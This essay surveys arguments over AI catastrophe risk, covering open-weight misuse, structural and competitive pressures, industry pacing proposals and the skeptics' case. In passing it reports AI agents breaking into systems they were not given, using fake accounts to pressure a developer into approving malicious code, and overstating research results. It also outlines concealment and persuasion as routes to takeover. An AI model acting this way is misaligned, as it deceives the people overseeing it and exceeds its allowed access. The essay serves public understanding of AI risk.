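A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users and close accounts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of getting through within eight tries. But repeated attempts may expose the attacker, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

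None of these safeguards work with an *open-weight* model, one that anybody can download and run. Users can train the refusals out of it, the developer can't see what they do with it, and nobody can recall the copies. These models also have great benefits, including for researchers and for companies that can't send private data to an outside firm. The risk of misuse depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

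The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the gap with the best public closed models was about three months on general benchmarks. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By that estimate, today's downloadable models should be roughly as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview was in April. If the gap stays the same, a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive around the middle of 2027.

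### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Optimists reply that defenders have AI too. Software makers can use the same models as criminals to find flaws first, and they already do so on a large scale. The Linux project, which maintains software that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in the autumn of 2026. If AI eventually makes software much harder to break into, defenders could gain the advantage.

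The NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks attackers currently benefit more from AI than defenders do. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), he argues that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defending agent often can't tell whether it has made anything safer. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a failed defensive measure can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive step. A fix also protects only the organisations that install it, and many are slow to do so.

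Biology is probably worse for defenders. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. AI might have saved some of those days, but testing, manufacturing and distribution took most of the year. An attacker also has slow physical work to do, but can finish it before anyone knows there is a threat. AI could still help defenders a good deal by detecting outbreaks earlier, which is part of the case for policies built on resilience.

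### How large could the harm be?

There is good evidence that cyberattacks using AI could cause large damage. Attackers already use AI to break into important institutions, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Killing millions of people this way is much harder because, as with an accidental blackout, the failure would have to be widespread and last a long time. Most criminals would have no reason to try. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, though it will probably make them faster and more efficient.

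A biological attack could plausibly cause mass death, given that the natural influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. It is much less clear whether AI would enable someone to cause such a pandemic if they could not do so otherwise. The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models gave beginners modest help at most. Nobody has shown that this is still true of current models, or that it was ever true for trained biologists.

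Extinction would require far more. A disease would have to kill almost everyone, including people in remote places and people who isolate themselves, or leave too few survivors for humanity to recover. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, and European societies recovered. An attacker might release several engineered diseases at once, but none of these trials or incidents shows whether that could end humanity. If someone cites the Zero Energy result as evidence of extinction risk, an official can reasonably ask how a break-in on a simulated network would lead to human extinction.

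## Could AI lead to catastrophe without an accident or a malicious user?

Structural risk comes from pressures that push people into choices that are dangerous when everyone makes them, and it can arise without a faulty AI system or a malicious user.

In early 2019 most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this drew attention to the system that failed or the person who abused it, which is only the last step in what is often a much longer chain of causes. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

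Their test is to imagine that one actor, such as a careless engineer or an aggressive general, had behaved better. If the danger would have been roughly the same, its causes are structural. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and their existing situation can also affect how safely they build AI.

### Railways and nuclear weapons

European armies in 1914 depended on railways to mobilise, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Waiting while a rival mobilised meant risking defeat, so even governments with mainly defensive aims had a reason to hurry. By this account, the railways helped cause the First World War even though they worked as intended.

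Historians still dispute how much the railway timetables mattered. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the German army east against Russia instead of west against France. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise such a change. The general who had run the army's railway section later insisted that it had been possible. If he was right, the technology constrained people less than they believed, and a better adviser might have given the Kaiser another option. Officials who hear that competition leaves a company or a country "no choice" should check whether that is true.

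A state is reluctant to launch a nuclear attack if its victim could still retaliate, so nuclear powers hide some of their missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. In the future, AI could make these missiles easier to find by sifting through huge amounts of sensor data. A government that feared losing its weapons to a surprise attack would then be under pressure to use them first in a crisis. Its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to strike even earlier, whether or not either side used AI in the fighting.

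This example does well on the one-actor test, because a peaceful leader could not easily convince a frightened rival that its missiles were safe. It could also lead directly to millions of deaths. But it remains a conjecture, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe say its plausibility "remains to be seen". An attacker would have to find nearly all the other side's weapons at about the same time, while the defender could use AI to hide them better. Even so, a government might act out of fear before anyone had built a system that could find the weapons.

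### The brakes that Uber switched off

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. They feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

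The safety driver could still have prevented this crash, but was looking at a phone. In November 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board named that distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Waymo, a rival in the same market, had driven more test miles without killing a pedestrian. Competition may have made such a crash more likely, but not inevitable, and Uber's managers were responsible for how they responded to that competition.

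This pressure is harder to relieve between countries because no higher authority can set common rules for them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew autonomous weapons carried a serious accident risk. Work thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

### Would one careful AI company make a difference?

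The leading AI companies face similar pressure, with much more at stake. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some feared executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous and can't show how common these fears are among thousands of staff. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

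Suppose three AI companies each had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 5.9%. If one company stopped entirely, that would fall to about 4%, roughly a third lower. But if the other two took over its customers and researchers and hurried, and their chances rose to 3% each, the total would return to 5.9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the structural argument depends on how rivals would respond, and nobody has good evidence about that.

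Companies also use this argument to justify staying in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave authoritarian powers to build it. That may be true, but the belief also serves his interests as the head of an AI company.

### The proposals to slow down together

The essay proposes slowing how fast companies improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can produce "a race to the bottom". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that incentives are driving the race but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning. A leader may gain from a general slowdown, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. That is a good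 reason to have somebody else set the pace, though it does not show that the proposal is wrong.

In November, Amodei (2026) put more weight on individual responsibility in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. The essay also proposes principles for legislation that would constrain the companies' choices, including outside evaluators working inside the companies and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through these principles one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

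The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more technical proposal that developers agree on "common limits" and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rely partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower perplexity means a more capable model. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman still defend competition, which they say drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

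Perplexity is awkward to compare between companies because their models split text differently into pieces called tokens. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If two models predict a word equally well, but one splits it into two tokens and the other uses one, the first model's average error per token will be half as large. A naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic much closer to the limit. Measuring the error per letter instead would mostly solve this.

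Companies could also respect the limit and carry on racing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but noted that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage companies to put more effort into that stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide up their computing power. Outsiders would need to verify those figures before rivals could rely on them.

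A joint slowdown might also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to protect customers from cartels. Customers could sue companies that agreed to slow down, arguing that the agreement had deprived them of better products, and fear of such lawsuits might discourage cooperation. If a government imposed a limit on every company, the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

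### Losing influence gradually

Competition might also lead to catastrophe slowly, with no single moment at which anyone loses control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and boycott. A less obvious reason is that economies and governments need people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and workers spend their wages on things they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate them and grant them rights.

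Now suppose that AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, and that no AI system plots against anyone. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Wages shrink as a share of income, and ordinary people's wishes have less effect on what companies produce. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws that would reverse the trend.

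In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable and may even grow richer, but have little say in what happens. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. Only the extreme outcome would obviously kill people. Whether permanent, comfortable powerlessness counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what makes human life go well, which technical experts have no special authority to decide.

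*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different scenario, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse. In the paper's thought experiment, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hacked household devices attack power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. Blackouts and market crashes show that small failures can spread and grow like this within a single system. Nobody knows whether a whole civilisation could fail this way and never recover.

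Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow things down. People resist, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and when American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could also lead to quite different results, so a uniform, worldwide loss of influence seems less likely.

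The critique is right that a smooth decline is implausible, but its examples are only somewhat reassuring. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose that leverage once employers can use AI instead. People would therefore have to act while they still had bargaining power, and the two sides disagree about whether people would. Jedlička also accepts that disempowerment remains possible, and thinks the struggle over AI could turn violent.

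Oil-rich states provide a partial test, since they too can raise money without taxing their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive this kind of change, though Norway still needs people to run its economy and its government.

### Is "structural" too broad to be useful?

The three routes overlap. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, and competition might also lead a company to release a model that criminals then misuse. An official who added separate estimates for accidents, misuse and structural risk could therefore count the same catastrophe twice. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. In a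 later comment, one of the post's authors called the categories mostly an unnecessary abstraction, because malice, incompetence and incentives usually combine when things go wrong.

The labels also affect whom people blame. In the discussion of his *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Rohin Shah, another participant, has the opposite worry. He notes that people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Shah's point matters for policy because a company can use competitive pressure as an excuse. Uber's engineers, for example, were under pressure, but they still chose to switch off the brakes.

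*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also avoids putting each danger in a single category, by describing it on several scales, such as intent and the number of agents involved. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the remedy must lie in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs, so making each model obey its user would not be enough.

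The harder objection is that incentives lie behind almost every disaster, so calling a risk "structural" explains nothing. To explain something and be testable, a structural claim has to specify the pressure, who is under it, and what would happen if one of them resisted. If a leading AI company slowed down for a year and its rivals did not speed up, the claim that no company can usefully slow down alone would look weak. If AI took over most paid work while wages and voters' influence held up, the central argument of Kulveit and colleagues would look weak too. A warning that AI will "destabilise society" includes no such prediction, and officials can fairly ask for one before acting on the warning.

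## What are the strongest arguments that the fears are exaggerated, and how well do they hold?

People who think the fears are exaggerated give at least six reasons. Some, if correct, would make any AI catastrophe less likely. Others count only against extinction and leave open a disaster that kills a billion people. Another is about the motives of the people giving the warnings and has little bearing on the danger itself.

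People can doubt that AI will soon cause human extinction and still think it is dangerous, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, does. Within two days of Coxon's warning, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that readers didn't need to worry about human extinction by 2030. Less than a month later, he predicted on television that AI would cause deaths and argued that the industry could not be left to regulate itself, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. An official who saw only the headline of the September essay might wrongly conclude that Marcus wasn't worried about AI.

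### AI will spread slowly, and people will stay in control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most careful case that AI will change the world gradually. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. A normal technology can transform society, but the change takes decades, during which people find and fix what goes wrong.

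The original essay distinguishes between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products, which is slow. Invention can move much faster than the other two. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

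Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't spotted the infection yet. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators wary of new tools.

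Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wariness to keep people in control. Organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has handled unimportant ones well, and a system that took orders too literally would fail early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. People can also keep control without approving every action. Companies can audit a system before using it, restrict what it can reach, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically, like those stock markets adopted after the crash of May 2010.

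Much of this is persuasive, especially against anyone who expects AI to take over most of the economy in a year or two. Slow change would also give people more time to resist the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they put no probabilities on the others. Someone could agree that the median outcome is slow and manageable, still think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, and want to prepare for it, just as people insure their homes against fires that probably won't happen.

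The argument also assumes that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, and events in 2026 have weakened that assumption. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, and no bank or hospital had adopted them. Slow adoption protects people from a system that needs an institution's permission to act, but not from one that breaks in. Criminals also seem to be adopting AI without institutional delays. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks over a single autumn.

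Narayanan and Kapoor use historical examples to argue that competition doesn't have to cause an unstoppable race to the bottom on safety. Steamboat owners, meatpackers and mining companies all cut corners until regulation made them bear the costs. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious company, Waymo, has done better than its more aggressive rivals. This is a fair argument, but the older industries mostly became safe after a long series of accidents, each small enough to learn from. Relying on that process would be a poor plan for a hazard whose first serious accident might kill millions. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly exclude military AI, which they agree is an area of concern, so their argument doesn't apply to fears about AI and a nuclear first strike.

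In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, written after the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom had treated the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment. They had already argued in their 2025 essay that the best defences lie outside the model, in hardening whatever it might attack. That advice seems to have held up well, since the same defences work against criminals using AI and against stray agents.

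### Superintelligence is incoherent, or a long way off

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. That idea ranks species on a single scale of intelligence, with people near the top and future machines far above them. They argue that nobody can measure intelligence on one scale, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, humans are powerful because of their tools and AI is one more tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

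In chess, this comparison still favours the machine, because a human partner can hardly improve on the computer's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that few real-world tasks will turn out like chess. For example, they expect trained people to keep up with AI at forecasting political events and at persuading others to act against their own interests. They deserve credit for making predictions that can be tested.

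Marcus makes a milder claim, that superintelligent machines don't exist yet but presumably will eventually. That is an argument about dates.

Events in the autumn of 2026 weakened the view that such systems are distant. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, which fits the view that AI is a tool that helps people achieve more, but he also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). By the end, the partnership was starting to resemble chess, where human partners now add little to the best programs. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the models broke into the network without a human partner.

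Both are areas where a computer can check an attempt quickly and cheaply. AI seems to do less well where each attempt needs an expensive experiment. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that excel at this sort of work, so the result is evidence that an explosion had not already begun. It is only weak evidence that one is far off, because OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on shorter research tasks between March and October.

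Some skeptics accept that AI systems have new abilities but dispute what the rogue-agent incidents mean. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the popular description of the incidents but say the systems still pose risks. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, also thinks people have misread the incidents but sees real risks elsewhere.

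The dispute over the word "superintelligence" may matter less than it appears to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and that people could lose control if AI systems gained enough power. They differ from many safety researchers over how to prevent this. Those researchers try to ensure that a very capable system has acceptable goals, because they doubt that anyone can keep power away from it, while Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on denying it power because they doubt that anyone can guarantee its goals. Neither approach looked reliable in 2026, when AI agents pursued unintended goals and got into computers they had not been given access to.

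Even if this argument is completely right, it doesn't rule out misuse, because a group that wanted to start a pandemic would need only a competent AI assistant.

### Killing everyone is physically very hard

A hostile superintelligence would still need some way to kill about eight billion people, many of them in remote places. In 2025 the research institute RAND published a study of whether an AI could do this, leaving aside whether it would want to. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. With an engineer and a mathematician, he tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They defined extinction as the death of every human, so the collapse of civilisation did not count.

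They examined three threats. Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to target everyone or irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The result would be cataclysmic, but some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

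Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that together came close to 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that the AI would also have to reach communities that cut themselves off.

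The third threat was to the climate. Ordinary global warming would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere for humans to live. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but the AI would have to arrange production of the gases without international monitors stopping it.

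The team found that human extinction would be immensely difficult to cause but couldn't rule it out, so its findings did not fully support the skeptical hypothesis. It also concluded that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need an objective that required human extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

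Officials can watch for signs that AI systems are meeting the four requirements on this list. The agents of 2026 have shown early forms of persuasion and concealment, such as using fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. They came nowhere near controlling a chemical industry, and they depended entirely on people to generate their electricity and make their chips. The ability to carry on without humans looks the furthest away of the four, and progress in robotics would probably give some warning of it.

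People who expect doom answer that RAND considered only the weapons humans know about. They argue that a chess player can't say which moves a strong program will use to win, but can safely predict that it will. The analogy has some force, but a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, while in the real world people start with nearly all the advantages, including the factories, the armies and the off switches. An appeal to unknown weapons is also impossible to check, and it would defeat any physical argument. Marcus complains that he has never seen anyone from that camp explain with any sophistication how a motive and superintelligence would lead to the death of every human. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt so far, but still finds that part of the book weak. It seems reasonable to ask the warners for a fuller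 explanation than they have supplied.

None of this is evidence against a catastrophe short of extinction, so anyone who cites the RAND study as proof that AI is safe has misread it. The pathogen that left 800,000 survivors would still have killed almost everyone, and a nuclear war that humanity survived would be the worst event in its history. The study's result also doesn't cover futures in which people live on without any control over their affairs. In Scientific American, Vermeer opposes shutting down AI because people care a great deal about its benefits, but recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance.

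### Nobody can test the scenarios

If no observation could count against a theory, observations can't support it either. Some versions of the AI fear come close to this. In them, misbehavior is evidence that a model is misaligned, and good behavior is evidence that it is hiding its true goals until it is strong enough to win.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) re-examines two of the best-known warnings of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the scenario *AI 2027*. Both depend on an intelligence explosion producing a superintelligence that proves to be misaligned and lethal, and nobody has observed any of these steps.

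Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They use the word in an unusual sense, to mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research might tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and they settled the question with further measurements rather than dismissing the risk for lack of proof. A risk that is speculative in this sense can be well worth worrying about.

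In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find out how much of the AI dispute measurement could settle, using 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast. They developed their method on five interviews, including ones with Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, an AI enthusiast. Language models split what each guest said into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists, pair by pair, to find where their reasoning first diverged.

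On existential risk, only about 1% of these disagreements were moral, so Andreessen and Yudkowsky probably aren't arguing over whether human extinction would be bad. Around 37% were about what causes what, and another 27% were over forecasts that the speakers gave no reasons for. Most of the causal disputes rested on whether people design AI systems or whether the important properties of those systems emerge in ways their makers can't foresee.

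The paper's worked example compares LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that designers can control how it behaves, much as engineers made jet engines safe over decades. Yampolskiy replies that modern AI comes from training processes nobody properly understands, that no test can rule out deception, and that a single failure could be fatal.

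Truong and colleagues sort such disputes by how much evidence could help resolve them. Experiments and simulations could directly address some, such as what a regulation would do or whether people could manage a catastrophe once it began. Research could narrow others without settling them, including whether safeguards can keep a very capable system under control. They regard a third group as clashes of world view that evidence will do little to resolve, such as whether danger is inherent in advanced AI or comes only from human misuse. The sorting is their own judgement, and the arguments come from podcast guests, who are not a cross-section of experts. The models' extraction of those arguments was also imperfect. Two human reviewers had reservations about 11 of the 109 chains of reasoning they checked, and noticed arguments that the models had missed.

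Still, some of the fears can be tested. Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence was once only a thought experiment, but the July attack on Hugging Face, which could have counted against it, gave it some support. Claims about misuse are easier to test, as the laboratory trials with novices show. But nobody can test the final step in advance, which is permanent loss of control to a system much more capable than any that exists.

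The optimists' argument also depends on a final step that can't be tested. LeCun predicts that society will build guardrails as fast as it needs them, but this prediction concerns the same future systems as the catastrophe scenarios, so no experiment on present systems can confirm it. We should be less confident in a claim that nobody can test, but that isn't by itself a reason to believe the opposite claim.

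### Earlier prophecies of doom did not come true

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argued that every important new technology, from electric light and the car to radio and the internet, has set off a panic that it would destroy society or the world. Those panics look silly now, so this one probably will too.

The examples of past fears about technology are weaker evidence than they seem. People worried that electric light, radio and the internet would cause accidents, corrupt the young or ruin trades, but hardly any scientists thought these technologies could end the human race. The car doesn't support the optimists' argument well, because road crashes kill more than a million people a year. Society may well have been right to accept cars anyway, but the people who warned that they would kill on a huge scale were correct.

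Far fewer technologies have led serious people to fear for humanity's survival. Physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations showed it would not. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny self-copying machines that could consume the living world, and later some people feared that a particle collider would create a black hole. The fears about ignition and the collider were false alarms, and nobody has built Drexler's machines. The danger of nuclear war remains, and the Petrov incident shows that luck has played some part in avoiding it so far.

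Genetic engineering is probably the best example for skeptics. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating new diseases. The next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. The feared epidemics never came, and regulators relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. Experts had overestimated the danger, but their precautions were fairly undemanding and easy to reverse, so the mistake did little lasting damage.

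AI has its own record of failed predictions, many of them promises of progress. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, hoped that ten men could make significant progress towards thinking machines in two months. Decades of such promises are a good reason to distrust confidently dated predictions from both enthusiasts and doomsayers.

Arguing from survival has a deeper problem, which is that survivors would see a perfect record whether the past risks had been large or small. Suppose that ten new technologies had each carried a 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would survive all ten about 35% of the time, and the survivors would look back on ten false alarms. In the other cases, nobody would be left to record what happened. Some philosophers reply that survival is still a little evidence of low risk, because people are more likely to be alive in a world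 where the risks were low. That disagreement is unresolved, but on either view the record is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

The historical record can be better evidence about catastrophes that leave survivors. If the chance of a large nuclear war had been 10% in every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, the odds of reaching 2026 without one would have been well under one in a thousand. We can therefore be fairly sure that the average risk was lower. Similarly, new technologies have seldom killed millions of people at once, which is a reason to start with a low estimate for AI.

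How far to move from that starting point depends on how similar AI is to what came before. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes that some ancient natural cataclysms might have wiped out humanity had they happened today, and it counts nuclear weapons, engineered biology and AI among newer, human-made dangers. Humans have survived volcanoes and asteroids for about 300,000 years, which suggests that these are unlikely to wipe us out in any given century. Survival so far is much less reassuring about capable AI agents, which have existed for perhaps two years.

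### The fears serve the industry and distract from present harms

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the AI industry has taught the public to be afraid. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he asks why a junior researcher's resignation caused such a frenzy in September 2026 when the warnings themselves were years old. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, so warnings about the danger of those inventions flatter their makers. Journalists, he argues, assume that the people who build the technology must know best, and hardly ask where their claims come from. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly argues that technology leaders present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

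Marcus also believes that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that investors put in billions more each time somebody predicts the end of the world. His essay doesn't show that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had other reasons to be interested in AI, but the two have certainly grown together.

These critics dispute whether expertise in building AI makes someone an authority on how it will affect the world. They don't accuse the people giving the warnings of lying. Marcus finds good reason to think that people at some of the companies sincerely believe what they say, and Ball suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth. The critics' point is fair, because knowing how to train a language model doesn't give someone special knowledge of epidemics, warfare or politics, and RAND's analysis needed some of that knowledge.

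The claim that the industry imposed the story on everyone else fits the history less well. The industry may have amplified the fear and profited from it, but it did not invent it. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, half a century before OpenAI existed. Bostrom, whose 2014 book Ball mentions, was a university philosopher. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

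Even a proven financial motive would not make a warning false. Whether AI could kill millions of people depends on what the systems can do and on how well people protect themselves. A motive does affect how much someone's word is worth as evidence. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because warnings attract investors, then a listener should be exactly as worried after the warning as before, not less. The listener has to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the executive, such as AISI's tests or the trials with novices. The same goes for reassurance from a company that would lose money if governments took the danger seriously.

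A separate argument is that fears of extinction distract from harms such as biased software, fabricated images and lost jobs. If attention is limited, critics argue, any given to extinction is taken from these problems. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

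Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated various risks. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

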